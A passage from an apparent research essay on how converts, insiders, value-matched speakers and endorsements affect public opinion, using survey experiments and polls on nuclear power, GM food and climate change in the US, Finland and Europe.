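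In the last row, the listener learns almost nothing from the conversion, because the industry could have found a convert anyway. The calculation covers only the fact that someone changed sides. Listeners can still check a paid convert's arguments, and if converts persuade mainly through arguments, payment should make them less persuasive by a smaller amount than the table suggests.

Payment also can't put off people who don't know about it. In March 2007 the Center for Media and Democracy, a group critical of the public relations industry, searched for news items since the previous April that cited Moore on nuclear power, and found that only about one in eight mentioned his financial tie to the nuclear industry. Many readers probably took him for an independent environmentalist, but nobody measured how many of them he persuaded, or how they would have reacted if the news items had mentioned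 his funding.

Converts face this suspicion even when industry isn't paying them. Tea Törmänen, a Finnish biologist, describes a climate march in Glasgow in 2021 where she and other supporters of nuclear power carried placards. An angry young man demanded to know whether the industry was paying her. She told him that philanthropic grants funded her organisation and that she was worried about her children's future. By her account, he calmed down, defended her against another protester and left with a leaflet.

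### The Finnish Greens

Whole parties can change sides too. Finland's Green Party left the government in 2002 to protest a decision to allow a new reactor. In May 2022, its members voted to describe nuclear power as sustainable energy and to make it easier to approve small reactors. Lynas (2022) reported in *Finland's Green Party endorses nuclear power* that it was the first Green party to take such a position.

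*How Finland's Green Party Chose Nuclear Power* (Törmänen, 2022) describes a change that took 14 years. In 2008 some members formed a group that called for policy based on scientific evidence and for judging energy sources by their emissions. Others told them they were in the wrong party, and some accused them of taking the industry's money. The group kept discussing nuclear power, stayed polite, and won over several senior figures, including former party leaders. In 2014 the party stopped calling for existing plants to close early.

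Some of the change came from new members. Törmänen, who voted at the 2022 assembly, had led a liberal party and a pro-technology environmental society before she joined the Greens in 2019. A party can therefore reverse its position even if some of its members never change their minds, so its conversion is a weaker signal than an individual's.

Finnish Green voters began to soften their opposition to nuclear power well before the party did. In a poll from around 2010, 37% of them had a negative view of nuclear power, down from 57% five years earlier, and 21% were in favour, according to World Nuclear News' *Finns more positive towards nuclear*. Nuclear Engineering International reported that in 2017 four Green candidates who had dropped their own opposition said about a third of party members would accept nuclear power at least under some conditions.

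The wider public also moved first. The table comes from a long series of polls commissioned by the trade association Finnish Energy. *Opinions on nuclear power* (Nurmela, 2025) reports the series, and *Nuclear power remains popular in Finland* (Finnish Energy, 2026) gives the latest figures. The polls switched from telephone interviews to an online panel in 2025.

| Date | Positive view of nuclear power | Negative view |
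|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | 41% | 22% |
| April 2019 | 49% | 15% |
| April 2021 | 49% | 16% |
| April 2022, a month before the Greens' vote | 60% | 11% |
| April 2023 | 68% | 6% |
| April 2024 | 61% | 9% |
| April 2025 | 68% | 9% |
| April 2026 | 66% | 8% |

Support had reached a record before the Greens voted. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 probably contributed more than the Greens did to the 11-point rise in the year to April 2022, because it made Finns worry about depending on Russian energy. In a separate survey, Finnish Energy (2023) found that the share who ranked energy self-sufficiency among their top three policy goals rose from 52% in 2021 to 72% in autumn 2022, while the share who chose cutting emissions fell from 55% to 39%. The Greens had justified their change mainly on climate grounds, but the climate was becoming less of a priority for the public.

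Sweden provides a rough comparison. Support for nuclear power there rose from 40% to 54% between 2021 and 2022 even though the Swedish Green Party still opposed it, so a rise of this size can clearly happen without a Green party changing sides. Finland's Greens may have contributed to the further increase in support there by April 2023, but the country's new Olkiluoto 3 reactor also began regular production that month, and most of the increase had disappeared a year later.

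The party's own supporters are the most likely to have followed it. In autumn 2022, a few months after the vote, 52% of them wanted more nuclear power and 23% wanted less. By October 2025, only 32% wanted more, 46% were content with the current level and 13% wanted less, according to Energiateollisuus' *Suomalaisten energia-asenteet 2025* (2025). The 2025 figures come from just 69 Green supporters, and the share of all Finns who wanted more also fell, from 65% to 54%. Without a comparable survey from just before the vote, it is impossible to say whether the party's endorsement changed its supporters' minds.

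On balance, the party seems to have followed its voters. The same may be true elsewhere. Törmänen notes that 67% of voters for D66, a Dutch liberal party that had always rejected nuclear power, wanted to expand it. In Britain, the campaign group Greens For Nuclear Energy (2022) reported that Green sympathisers supported nuclear power in an Ipsos poll it had commissioned, although the group has an interest in that result.

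A party can also accept nuclear power without changing its mind about it. In autumn 2022, Germany's Greens agreed to keep some reactors available for the winter because of the energy crisis. DW's *German Greens agree to extend nuclear due to energy crisis* quotes their economy minister, Robert Habeck, still describing nuclear power and fossil fuels as "the problem". Such a concession is politically difficult for a Green party, but voters can infer from it only that gas was scarce, not that reactors are safe.

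### The engineers who resigned

The converts so far all moved towards accepting a technology, but three nuclear engineers moved the other way. Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor were managers in General Electric's nuclear division in San Jose, California, and had spent many years designing and servicing reactors. In February 1976 they resigned on the same day, saying nuclear power had become too dangerous. Later that month they testified to Congress about weaknesses in reactor design and the risk of human error.

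Unlike Lynas and Moore, the engineers had direct experience of the technology they were judging. They also gave up well-paid careers, which was evidence that they believed their own warning. They had inside knowledge of the company and no longer had jobs to protect, so listeners who suspected the industry of hiding faults had reason to take them seriously.

Opponents soon pointed out that the three men belonged to Creative Initiative, a spiritual movement in northern California whose members were campaigning against nuclear power. This did not show that their technical criticisms were wrong, but it allowed sceptics to attribute the resignations to the movement's influence, much as Moore's critics attributed his views to money. The earlier calculation about converts also applies here, because the industry employed thousands of engineers and a few would probably have come to oppose it even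 if reactors were safe. The three men's testimony was more informative where it described specific faults that other people could check.

The engineers joined the campaign for Proposition 15, on which Californians voted that June. The measure would have blocked new nuclear plants and gradually restricted existing ones unless two conditions were met. The companies had to accept full liability for accidents, and the state legislature had to find, by a two-thirds majority, that the safety systems worked and the waste could be stored safely. Companies that built or ran reactors paid for much of the opposing campaign, which far outspent the supporters. About two-thirds of voters rejected the measure.

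The resignations were not enough to win the vote, but the result doesn't show how many votes they gained. A voter could also take the engineers' warning seriously and still vote No, because a few days earlier the state had adopted milder laws that stopped approval of new plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. Six other states rejected similar measures in November, most of them also by about two to one, so there is no sign that the engineers' campaigning won an unusual number of Yes votes in California. However, voters in the other states could have read about the resignations too.

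The experiment with Lynas's speech can't fill this gap because it tested only a change from opposing a technology to supporting it. Lyons and colleagues warn that the opposite change might work differently. An insider's warning could be more persuasive than Lynas's reassurance, because people tend to give more weight to bad news about a risk and because an insider may know things outsiders do not. It could also be less persuasive if the company can portray the insider as bitter or poorly informed. Researchers would need to test this before using Lynas's results to predict how people respond to AI insiders such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and warned about the technology he had helped create.

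## Why the same speaker persuades one group and not another

A Californian who feared nuclear power could see the General Electric engineers' resignations as proof of their honesty, while one who favoured it could attribute them to the influence of a spiritual movement. Trust ratings average over such differences, so to explain who persuades whom, we also need to know how listeners decide whether a speaker is on their side.

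### Shared values as a guide to expertise

Few people can check a nuclear engineer's calculations, but many will guess at her values from her job, her church or the causes she supports. If those values seem to clash with their own, they may doubt her honesty and her knowledge, for the same reasons they doubt a pesticide company's chemist.

The law professor Dan Kahan proposed a further reason. His theory of cultural cognition holds that people tend to form beliefs about risk that fit the values of their groups. One person's opinion about nuclear waste has almost no influence on where the government puts it, but it may affect what her friends and colleagues think of her. She therefore has more to lose by disagreeing with them than by being wrong, and through motivated reasoning she may hold unwelcome evidence to a higher standard without noticing it.

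### One professor, two conclusions

In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) tested whether people's values affect whom they accept as an expert. They surveyed 1,500 American adults and placed them on two scales, one from hierarchical (comfortable with rank and traditional authority) to egalitarian, and the other from individualist (people should look after themselves) to communitarian (society should look after them). They mainly compared hierarchical individualists, who tend to play down environmental dangers, with egalitarian communitarians, who tend to be suspicious of industry.

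Participants imagined that a friend was considering a book on a disputed subject and wanted to know whether its author was a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert. They saw his photograph, his qualifications and an excerpt. The researchers invented three authors, one each for climate change, nuclear waste and laws on carrying concealed handguns. Each had a doctorate from one leading university, was a professor at another and belonged to the National Academy of Sciences. Only the excerpt varied between participants. Half of them, chosen at random, read that the nuclear engineer thought waste could be buried safely deep underground, and the other half read that he thought this too dangerous.

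Hierarchical individualists were 72 percentage points less likely than egalitarian communitarians to accept the climate scientist as an expert when he warned of serious risk, but 54 points more likely when he called the evidence too uncertain. The gaps were around 60 points on handguns. They were much smaller on nuclear waste, between 22 and 31 points depending on which side the scientist took, but still large given that his qualifications stayed the same.

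The researchers also asked participants what most expert scientists believed. Among egalitarian communitarians, 78% said that most experts agreed global temperatures were rising, compared with 19% of hierarchical individualists. Neither group's answers were consistently closer to the National Academies' reports, which had accepted human-caused warming, endorsed deep burial of nuclear waste and found the evidence on handgun laws inconclusive. People who count only scientists they agree with as experts will come to think that most experts share their views. They can then accept a consensus message in principle while disputing which scientists count as experts.

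The experiment measured whether participants would call the professor an expert, not whether he changed anyone's mind about nuclear waste. Bayes' rule shows that these are separate questions. Suppose two listeners each think an unfamiliar professor has a 70% chance of being competent. Competent professors reach the right answer 90% of the time, and incompetent ones 50%. The professor then warns that burying the waste is dangerous.

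| Listener | Confidence that burial is safe, before | Confidence that burial is safe, after | Confidence that he is competent, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter of burial | 80% | 53% | 55% |
| Opponent of burial | 20% | 7% | 78% |

The listeners now disagree by 23 points about the professor, although neither has a group to be loyal to, because each judged him partly by whether he seems to be right. Yet his warning lowered both listeners' odds that burial is safe by the same factor, about 3.5.

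Kahan's results could come from group loyalty, earlier beliefs about the facts, or both. Researchers can try to separate group loyalty from earlier beliefs because the two overlap only partly. In the two studies in *Reasoning about climate change*, the correlations between party and belief about climate change were only 0.34 and 0.44, and most members of both parties accepted that humans were changing the climate. Comparing Republicans who accept this with Republicans who don't would show how much of the distrust of a climate scientist comes from the belief alone.

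### Conservative speakers on climate change

If listeners favour speakers who share their values, a campaign should choose speakers to match its audience. Matthew Goldberg and three colleagues (2021) tried this with Republicans in *Shifting Republican Views on Climate Change through Targeted Advertising*. According to The Journalist's Resource, they ran online advertisements for a month in summer 2019 in two closely contested congressional districts, one near St Louis and one near Atlanta.

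The videos featured Katharine Hayhoe, an evangelical Christian who studies climate change; Ron Keys, a retired Air Force general; Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman; and Jerry Taylor, the Republican president of a centrist think tank. Each spoke from personal experience. Keys, for instance, described rising seas as a threat to military bases. The researchers randomly chose which postal districts would get the videos, and people there saw about seven on average. They then surveyed 1,600 people, half from districts that got the videos and half from districts that didn't.

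| Share who agree | Republicans without videos | Republicans with videos | Democrats without videos | Democrats with videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming is real | 33% | 40% | 87% | 93% |
| Humans are causing it | 19% | 29% | 76% | 85% |
| It will harm future generations | 25% | 41% | No rise reported | No rise reported |

These are large differences for advertisements that people could ignore. But the survey included only 540 Republicans. If they were split evenly between the two kinds of district, a gap of up to about eight points could easily be due to chance, so the first result is weak and the third is the strongest. The researchers did not measure how long the effects lasted. They also targeted receptive people. According to Grist, the advertising company looked for conservatives with middling views on climate change.

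The control group saw no videos, so the experiment shows that the campaign worked but not that it worked because of the choice of speakers. A liberal scientist giving the same facts might have done as well. The speakers were picked to appeal to Republicans, but on the first two questions Democrats moved by 6 and 9 points, almost as much as Republicans, who moved by 7 and 10. Only the answers to the question about future generations suggest a special effect on Republicans.

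An earlier experiment by Kahan and other colleagues (2010) did vary the speaker. Participants read arguments for and against vaccinating schoolgirls against HPV, a virus that can cause cervical cancer, from invented experts whose appearance and publications hinted at their values. The cultural groups disagreed more when each argument came from the kind of expert participants would expect to make it, and less when the speakers swapped sides, so that people heard the unwelcome argument from someone who seemed to share their values. This is better evidence for matching speakers to audiences than the climate campaign, though it comes from a survey with fictional speakers.

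Appealing to themes an audience cares about may not be enough to persuade it. *How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy* (Singh and Swanson, 2017) presented climate change as a matter of national security, human rights or the environment. None of these frames made people in general think climate policy was more important, and some made Republicans think it was less important. Keys, a general, also talked about national security, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference in results to his rank. AI campaigners have also used conservative and religious speakers, whom a later section covers, in the hope that matching the speaker to the audience will persuade it.

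### The cost of taking sides

A speaker who pleases one group by declaring a loyalty may alienate another. In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for US president, criticising Donald Trump's handling of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment from summer 2021 in which a random half of 4,260 Americans read about the endorsement and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. The analysis covers the 3,885 who preferred either Biden or Trump.

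| Outcome | Effect on Trump supporters | Effect on Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Trust that *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| Trust that *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 |
| Trust that US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 |
| Trust that US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 |

The effects are in standard deviations. If half of Trump supporters had trusted *Nature*'s knowledge beforehand, a fall of 0.85 would leave only about 20% who did. Among Biden supporters, only the first gain was statistically significant. Opinions of the two candidates barely changed, so the endorsement lowered trust in the journal without measurably helping Biden.

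Zhang also gave participants a chance to act on their distrust by offering them articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus. The Delta variant was then spreading in the United States. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who weren't shown news of the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with about 23% of those who were.

Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure one had happened. This suggests they learned something new about the journal, and weren't merely annoyed by a reminder of politics. It also means that an organisation with a reputation for neutrality has the most trust to lose.

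Zhang's experiment doesn't measure how much damage the real endorsement did, because many Americans never heard of it and he did not check whether the distrust lasted. Scientists may still be able to argue for policies without losing much trust. In an earlier experiment that Zhang cites, by John Kotcher and colleagues (2017), scientists who argued for climate policies lost little or no credibility. Backing a candidate may differ because it shows political loyalty much more clearly.

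Near the end of the survey, Zhang showed everyone a statement, attributed to *Nature*, that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Trump supporters who knew of the journal's endorsement of Joe Biden trusted *Nature* much less, but they were not significantly less likely to believe the statement. This is only weak evidence that distrust of a messenger does little to weaken its message, because Zhang could have missed the difference even if these Trump supporters had ignored the statement. Consensus messages typically raise belief by only about 0.12 standard deviations, and his estimate of the difference had a margin of error of about 0.11.

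### Do people move in parallel?

From a long series of survey experiments, the political scientist Alexander Coppock concludes in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2021) that people of every political group move in the direction of the information they receive, and by similar amounts. The effects are small, typically about five percentage points or a tenth of a standard deviation, and between a third and a half of the effect remains ten days later. He found no case of backlash, in which an argument makes its opponents more opposed. His conclusion conflicts with what Kahan's theory seems to imply, that a good argument will persuade one group and leave another unmoved, or even push it the other way.

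In Coppock's view, researchers have mistaken dislike of a message or its messenger for failure to be persuaded. In the worked example above, a supporter of burial might call the professor a fraud when surveyed, yet be less sure than before that burial is safe.

Other large studies found similar results. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* tested 11 ways of changing views on climate change with 51,224 people, and found no significant difference in how much liberals' and conservatives' beliefs changed. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) gave Americans 48 messages on 24 policy issues for *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, and told some of them that their own party's leader, Trump or Biden, took the opposite view. The leader's position often changed people's views more than the argument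 did, but the argument was just as persuasive with it as without it. Brailey and Kelly (2024) reanalysed the experiment in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and confirmed its results.

Suppose an argument raises support for a policy by five points and a party leader's opposition lowers it by eight. People who hear both end up three points less supportive than people who hear neither. Without the argument, support would have been five points lower still, but a pollster who saw only the three-point drop might conclude that the argument had backfired.

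Coppock's claim covers facts and arguments. It excludes what he calls group cues, which are messages about which groups support which positions, and he agrees that these can push parties in opposite directions. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference in ten experiments on COVID-19 with 85,191 respondents. In October 2020, telling people that Trump endorsed a vaccine made Republicans more willing to take it and Democrats less willing. When information about how well vaccines worked had any effect, it moved the parties by similar amounts.

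Those experiments also show that speakers can fail to persuade members of their own party. By April 2021, endorsements from Biden and Barack Obama made unvaccinated Democrats, as well as unvaccinated Republicans, less willing to be vaccinated. Democrats who admired the two presidents may already have had the vaccine by then, so those still unvaccinated may have been people with weaker ties to the party.

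Real messages usually combine an argument with a speaker whose loyalties are known. In one of Coppock's experiments, people read a newspaper article by Rand Paul, a Republican senator, in favour of a flat income tax. Among participants recruited online, Republicans moved 1.13 points towards his view on a seven-point scale and Democrats moved 0.54. Coppock treats this as parallel movement because both groups moved in the same direction, but the difference in size would matter considerably to a campaign. Nobody read the article without Paul's name, so we can't tell whether Republicans moved further because of him or because they found the argument more agreeable. The ratio was similar in a second test, on policy professionals, but the difference between the parties there could be due to chance.

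Five other political scientists discussed the book's limits in *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023). Jamie Druckman pointed out that Coppock's experiments neither measured nor altered people's motives, so the absence of backlash does not rule out motivated reasoning, in which people reason to protect a view they favour. Andrew Little thought such reasoning would more often weaken a message's effect than reverse it. John Sides observed that Democrats and Republicans have moved apart on many issues in national polls, even though they move in the same direction in survey experiments. Little suggested that the findings are compatible, because members of both parties may respond alike to the same information but encounter different information in daily life.

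A distrusted speaker may lose most of her influence because fewer people choose to read her in the first place. That is probably the best way to reconcile the evidence. Kahan's experiment measured whom people would recommend as an expert, and Zhang's measured whose article they asked to read, while Coppock's and Tappin's measured the effect on people who had already read something. If *Nature*'s article moved every reader equally, the fall in requests from 37% to 23% would still cut its total effect on Trump supporters by more than a third.

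### GM food and nuclear power

The benefit of matching speakers to audiences also depends on whether the groups already disagree. In the United States, opinion on GM food barely differs by party. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats said GM food was worse for health than other food. Nuclear power divides people more. In Pew's 2024 survey, 67% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats favoured building more plants, as did 70% of men and 44% of women.

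Republicans and Democrats are not divided over GM food, but a prominent politician who took up GM crops as a cause might divide them, just as Trump's endorsement of a vaccine split the parties in their willingness to get it. In the experiment with real messages about GM food, people who often bought non-GMO products were less convinced by the reassuring texts, so a speaker who shares their concerns about food might reach them better than one who shares their party.

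Advocates of nuclear power have more reason to look for speakers whom Democrats trust, since Republicans already favour it more. The gain would probably be modest. Suppose a typical argument has an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, and a well-matched speaker doubles it, as the Republican response to Paul's article might suggest. If 40% of an audience already supported nuclear power, support would rise to 48% with the matched speaker and 44% with another. The gap between men and women was larger than the gap between the parties (26 points against 18), but none of these experiments tested whether women find a woman more persuasive on nuclear power.

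## What moved national opinion on nuclear power and GM food

Choosing the right speaker might gain a cause a few percentage points in an experiment, but national opinion on nuclear power has moved much further. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, drawing on archived polls, reports that 48% of Americans favoured building more nuclear power plants in 1976 and 31% opposed it. In 1986, 62% were opposed. By 2025, 59% were in favour, according to Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020*. Companies, scientists and campaigners argued about nuclear power throughout this period, but reactors also melted down, fuel prices rose and fell, and a generation grew up with no memory of the early accidents.

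### Nuclear power before and after the accidents

The table compares American polls from before and after three accidents and the energy crisis that followed Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The Harris figures come from a review of more than forty polls published in 1980 in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, and the figures on local plants come from Gallup.

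| Event | What the pollster measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Lead of supporters of more plants over opponents (Harris) | 26 points | 1 point shortly afterwards, 12 points by January 1980 |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Against a plant in their own area (Gallup) | 45% in June 1976 | 60% in April 1979 |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Against a plant in their own area (Gallup) | 60% in April 1979 | 73% in June 1986 |
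| Fukushima, March 2011 | In favour of using nuclear energy (Gallup) | 57% a few days earlier | 57% a year later |
| Energy crisis, 2022 | In favour of more plants (Pew) | 43% in 2020, 50% in 2021 | 57% in 2023, 59% in 2025 |

Americans were already turning against nuclear power before Three Mile Island, although the first two accidents also seem to have moved opinion against it. In October 1978, Harris found that 56% opposed a plant in their own community and 35% favoured one, a sharp reversal of its earlier results. When another pollster repeated the question shortly after the accident, the answers had barely changed, so most of the 15-point rise in opposition that Gallup recorded from 1976 to 1979 probably came before the accident. During those years the General Electric engineers resigned and several states voted on nuclear power, so campaigners may have had more influence then than they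 are usually credited with.

Chernobyl's effect is harder to judge because Gallup's two polls are seven years apart. Rosa (2001), in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, examined a series of polls that began in the mid-1970s and concluded that Americans were ambivalent after Three Mile Island until Chernobyl "crystallized" their opposition. But IEEE Spectrum reports that Rosa also linked much of the change to the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe in the early 1980s, and thought Chernobyl had little effect. Bisconti Research's *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* also says that support dipped only slightly after Chernobyl and was higher by the autumn, though the firm has ties to the nuclear industry. A campaigner who cites only the two Gallup polls has therefore shown very little about Chernobyl's effect, since Rosa drew conflicting conclusions from a long series.

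The same accident also affected opinion differently in different countries. After Three Mile Island, Resources found that opposition to nuclear power rose considerably in Canada and Sweden and hardly changed in Japan and West Germany. In France, opposition if anything fell, even though 76% of the French called the accident serious or worse.

People are also poor judges of what has changed their minds. After Fukushima, 38% of Americans told one pollster that the accident had made them less likely to support new plants, but in Gallup's polls support for nuclear energy was the same a year later. Some of the 38% had presumably opposed new plants all along. Asking people whether a scientist's speech or an executive's warning changed their minds has the same weakness.

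Support later fell without a new accident, reaching 44% in 2016. That was the only time Gallup has found a majority opposed to using nuclear energy. By 2025 support had recovered to 61%. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* suggests that low petrol prices made nuclear power seem less necessary in 2016 and that inflation raised support after 2021. In March 2026, 46% wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, the most since Gallup first asked in 2013, according to its *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026). However, 53% opposed a plant in their own area.

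Results from different questions should not be joined into one trend. In March 1999, 26% of Americans favoured building more plants in the poll that Rosa cites, while 45% supported using nuclear energy in an Associated Press poll reported in the Los Angeles Times (*U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says*). The review in *Resources* found that pollsters could shift opposition to new plants by 40 points just by changing how much assurance about safety they included in the question. That shift is larger than any speaker produced in the experiments described earlier.

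### GM food after 1996

Eurobarometer, the European Union's polling programme, asked people whether GM food should be encouraged. The table shows the percentage of those with an opinion who agreed. The average covers the 15 countries that belonged to the EU in 1996 and counts each country equally.

| | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 countries | 50 | 39 | 42 | 32 | 28 |
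| United Kingdom | 52 | 37 | 46 | 35 | 44 |
| France | 43 | 28 | 28 | 23 | 16 |
| Germany | 47 | 42 | 40 | 22 | 22 |
| Spain | 66 | 58 | 61 | 53 | 35 |
| Greece | 49 | 21 | 26 | 14 | 10 |

Support fell in 13 of the 15 countries between 1996 and 1999. It fell by 15 points in both Britain and France, where Monsanto advertised in 1998, and by an average of 9 points in the other countries. But support fell even more in Greece, Portugal and Belgium, so the advertising cannot be the main reason for the decline across Europe.

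Support for GM food recovered slightly by 2002 and then fell again, even though trust in the people responsible for biotechnology was rising. *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006) found that trust in university scientists, industry scientists and industry had improved substantially since 1999. Nanowerk's *Europeans and biotechnologies in 2010* (2010) reports that the biotechnology industry's score for trust minus distrust rose by 62 points between 1999 and 2010. If trust in these messengers were the main influence on opinion, support should have risen too.

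The trust questions were about biotechnology in general, which includes medicine, so Europeans may have come to trust companies that develop drugs while still doubting companies that sell seed. The share who expected biotechnology to improve their lives recovered from 41% in 1999 to 52% in 2005, so people who disliked GM food did not necessarily dislike the whole field or its scientists.

In the 2010 survey, support also depended heavily on the product. About 33% of Europeans supported apples made disease-resistant with a gene from another species, such as a bacterium. When the gene came from a wild apple, 55% did. The survey attributed both methods to European researchers, so the 22-point difference came from the product rather than who was offering it.

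In Eurobarometer's food safety surveys, 66% of Europeans said they were worried about GM ingredients in 2010, but only 27% did in 2019. Much of that fall comes from a change in the question. In 2010 people rated how worried they were about each risk, while in 2019 they picked their main concerns from a list, so someone mildly worried about GM food might have chosen pesticides instead.

The surveys since 2019 are more comparable with one another, and they show little change. The European Commission's *Food safety in the EU* (2025) found that 25% chose GM ingredients as a concern and 39% chose pesticide residues. Only 6% mentioned GM organisms or biotechnology when asked to describe their concerns in their own words. Newer methods such as genome editing were chosen by 9%, though only 37% had heard of them. GM food has become less prominent among Europeans' worries, but this doesn't mean they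 now approve of it.

Americans became more worried about GM food during part of this period. The share who told Pew it was worse for health than other food rose from 39% in 2016 to 49% in 2018 and 51% in 2019. In another Pew survey at about that time, 38% called GM food unsafe, 27% called it safe and 33% said they didn't know enough to say. So many of the worried answers in the other surveys may have come from people without a settled view.

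### What happened after the messengers spoke

If messengers caused large changes in opinion, polls should show some movement after their best-known interventions. The table lists the nearest comparable polls.

| Event | Measure | Poll before | Poll after |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Electric engineers resign, February 1976 | Americans for and against nuclear power | About 3 to 1 in favour | 2 to 1 in October 1978 |
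| Stewart Brand endorses nuclear power, 2005 | Americans against a local plant | 63% in March 2005 | 55% in March 2006 |
| Patrick Moore's industry-funded campaign begins, April 2006 | Americans against a local plant | 55% in March 2006 | 59% in March 2007 |
| Monsanto advertises and Árpád Pusztai gives his warning, summer 1998 | Britons in favour of GM food | 52% in 1996 | 37% in 1999 |
| National Academies report and laureates' letter, May and June 2016 | Americans who think GM food is worse for health | 39% in 2016 | 49% in 2018 |

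Opposition to a local nuclear plant fell after Brand's endorsement and rose after Moore's campaign began, although both men were environmentalists making a similar case. The rise is small enough to be due to chance. During the period when opposition fell, petrol prices jumped after Hurricane Katrina and Congress passed new subsidies for reactors. Concern about GM food rose 10 points after the Academies' report and the laureates' letter, the strongest statements of scientific support for GM food in the United States. They probably didn't cause the rise, since few Americans would have read either document and shops were filling with "non-GMO" labels at the time. Eurobarometer's question about encouraging GM food was last asked in 2010, so it can't show whether opinion changed after Mark Lynas's speech in 2013.

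American support for nuclear power rose by 16 points in Pew's surveys between 2020 and 2025. The arrival of a new generation can explain little of that rise. About 4 million Americans turn 18 each year, in an adult population of roughly 260 million, so newcomers replace about 8% of adults in five years. Even if every newcomer supported nuclear power and everyone who died had opposed it, support would have risen by only about 8 points, so many people must have changed their minds.

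A party leader is also unlikely to explain the whole rise, since support grew by 16 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026) found that the share who wanted the government to encourage nuclear power rose between 2022 and 2026 from 42% to 54% among Republicans and from 32% to 38% among Democrats. The Democratic increase came in the first year. The 2026 survey took place a few weeks into the American conflict with Iran, which had pushed up petrol prices.

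Scientists' opinions can't easily explain the earlier loss of support either, because they seem to have changed much less than the public's. In the early 1980s, Cohen and Lichter wrote in *Nuclear Power* that most experts still strongly supported nuclear energy as public opposition grew. Bisconti (2021) reports in *The Scientific Consensus on Nuclear Power Plant Safety One Year After Chernobyl* that 72% of a random sample of American scientists rated the safety of nuclear plants highly in 1987. Scientists could still have contributed if the public heard mostly from the critics among them, as Rothman and Lichter argued.

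Supporters' reasons for favoring nuclear power are one sign that messengers may have mattered in the recent recovery. In 2025, 40% of supporters told Pew that their main reason was that it was clean or low-carbon. Ten years earlier, HuffPost had reported that most Americans did not strongly associate nuclear power with solving climate change, and that 44% thought nuclear plants contributed to it. Hardly anyone works out a reactor's emissions themselves, so supporters must have learned this from someone. Converts such as Brand had been making that argument for years, but so had companies, scientists and politicians, and Pew did not ask people where they had heard it.

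### Can coverage itself raise opposition?

In the early 1980s the sociologist Allan Mazur proposed that the amount of news coverage affects public opinion more than what the speakers say. He thought people become more cautious whenever the media give a technological controversy a lot of attention, even if the coverage is balanced, and that opposition falls when coverage declines.

In the earlier worked example about two scientists, the listener became less sure that a technology was safe after hearing equally reliable experts disagree about it. A long run of balanced debates could make the public more worried in the same way, even if all the reporting was fair. Learning that a dispute exists may also worry people who had never thought about the risk.

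Opinion after Three Mile Island fits the hypothesis quite well. In Harris polls, the lead of supporters of new plants over opponents fell from 26 points to 1, then recovered to 19 by August 1979 as the accident left the headlines. A presidential commission published its report on the accident in late October, and in two polls that autumn opponents outnumbered supporters. By January supporters led again, by 12 points. Coverage had surged again that autumn without a second accident. But the commission had severely criticised the industry and its regulators, so the content of the news could have caused the second fall.

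Mazur had little direct evidence that news coverage changed opinion. He often compared the amount of coverage with signs of public reaction, such as the size of demonstrations or the number of threatening letters. But a large demonstration is news, so it can cause coverage as well as result from it. In 1994 he nevertheless said there was considerable evidence that opposition "rises and falls with the volume of reporting" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 1994).

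Later tests have had mixed results. Frewer, Miles and Marsh (2002), in *The Media and Genetically Modified Foods*, measured British attitudes before, during and after the heavy press coverage of GM food in spring 1999. People saw more risk while coverage was high and less once it had fallen, as Mazur would expect. But they also saw less benefit in GM food, and perceived benefit did not recover when the coverage ended. Their trust in regulators did not change.

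*Mazur's hypothesis on technology controversy and media* (Gutteling, 2005) found no support for the hypothesis in data on media content and public reactions to biotechnology from an international research project. Other tests have mostly found a weak relationship. The volume of coverage may matter most when a risk is new to people and coverage increases suddenly, as it did in Britain in 1999.

If Mazur was even partly right, a scientist who tries to reassure people about an obscure warning may persuade those who hear her and still leave the public more worried, because her reply starts an argument that the news covers. The polls don't show how often this happens.

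### Why persuasion shrinks outside an experiment

Outside an experiment, people may never see a message, and if they do, an opponent will often answer it before anyone asks their opinion.

In *Dynamic Public Opinion*, Chong and Druckman (2010) studied how competing messages work over time by giving people arguments for and against the Patriot Act (an American anti-terrorism law) and a plan to limit urban growth. Opposing arguments cancelled each other out when people read them together. When days or weeks separated the arguments, most people were influenced more by the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who had weighed each argument carefully as they read it, however, tended to keep their first opinion.

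Messages in Coppock's experiments typically shifted opinion by five points. If 40% of such a shift remains after ten days, the message's effect will have fallen to two points when an equally strong opponent speaks just before a vote.

| What a voter hears | Effect on support for the speaker's side on voting day |
|---|---|
| The speaker, on voting day, with no reply | +5 points |
| The speaker and the opponent, both on voting day | 0 |
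| The speaker ten days earlier, the opponent on voting day | −3 points |

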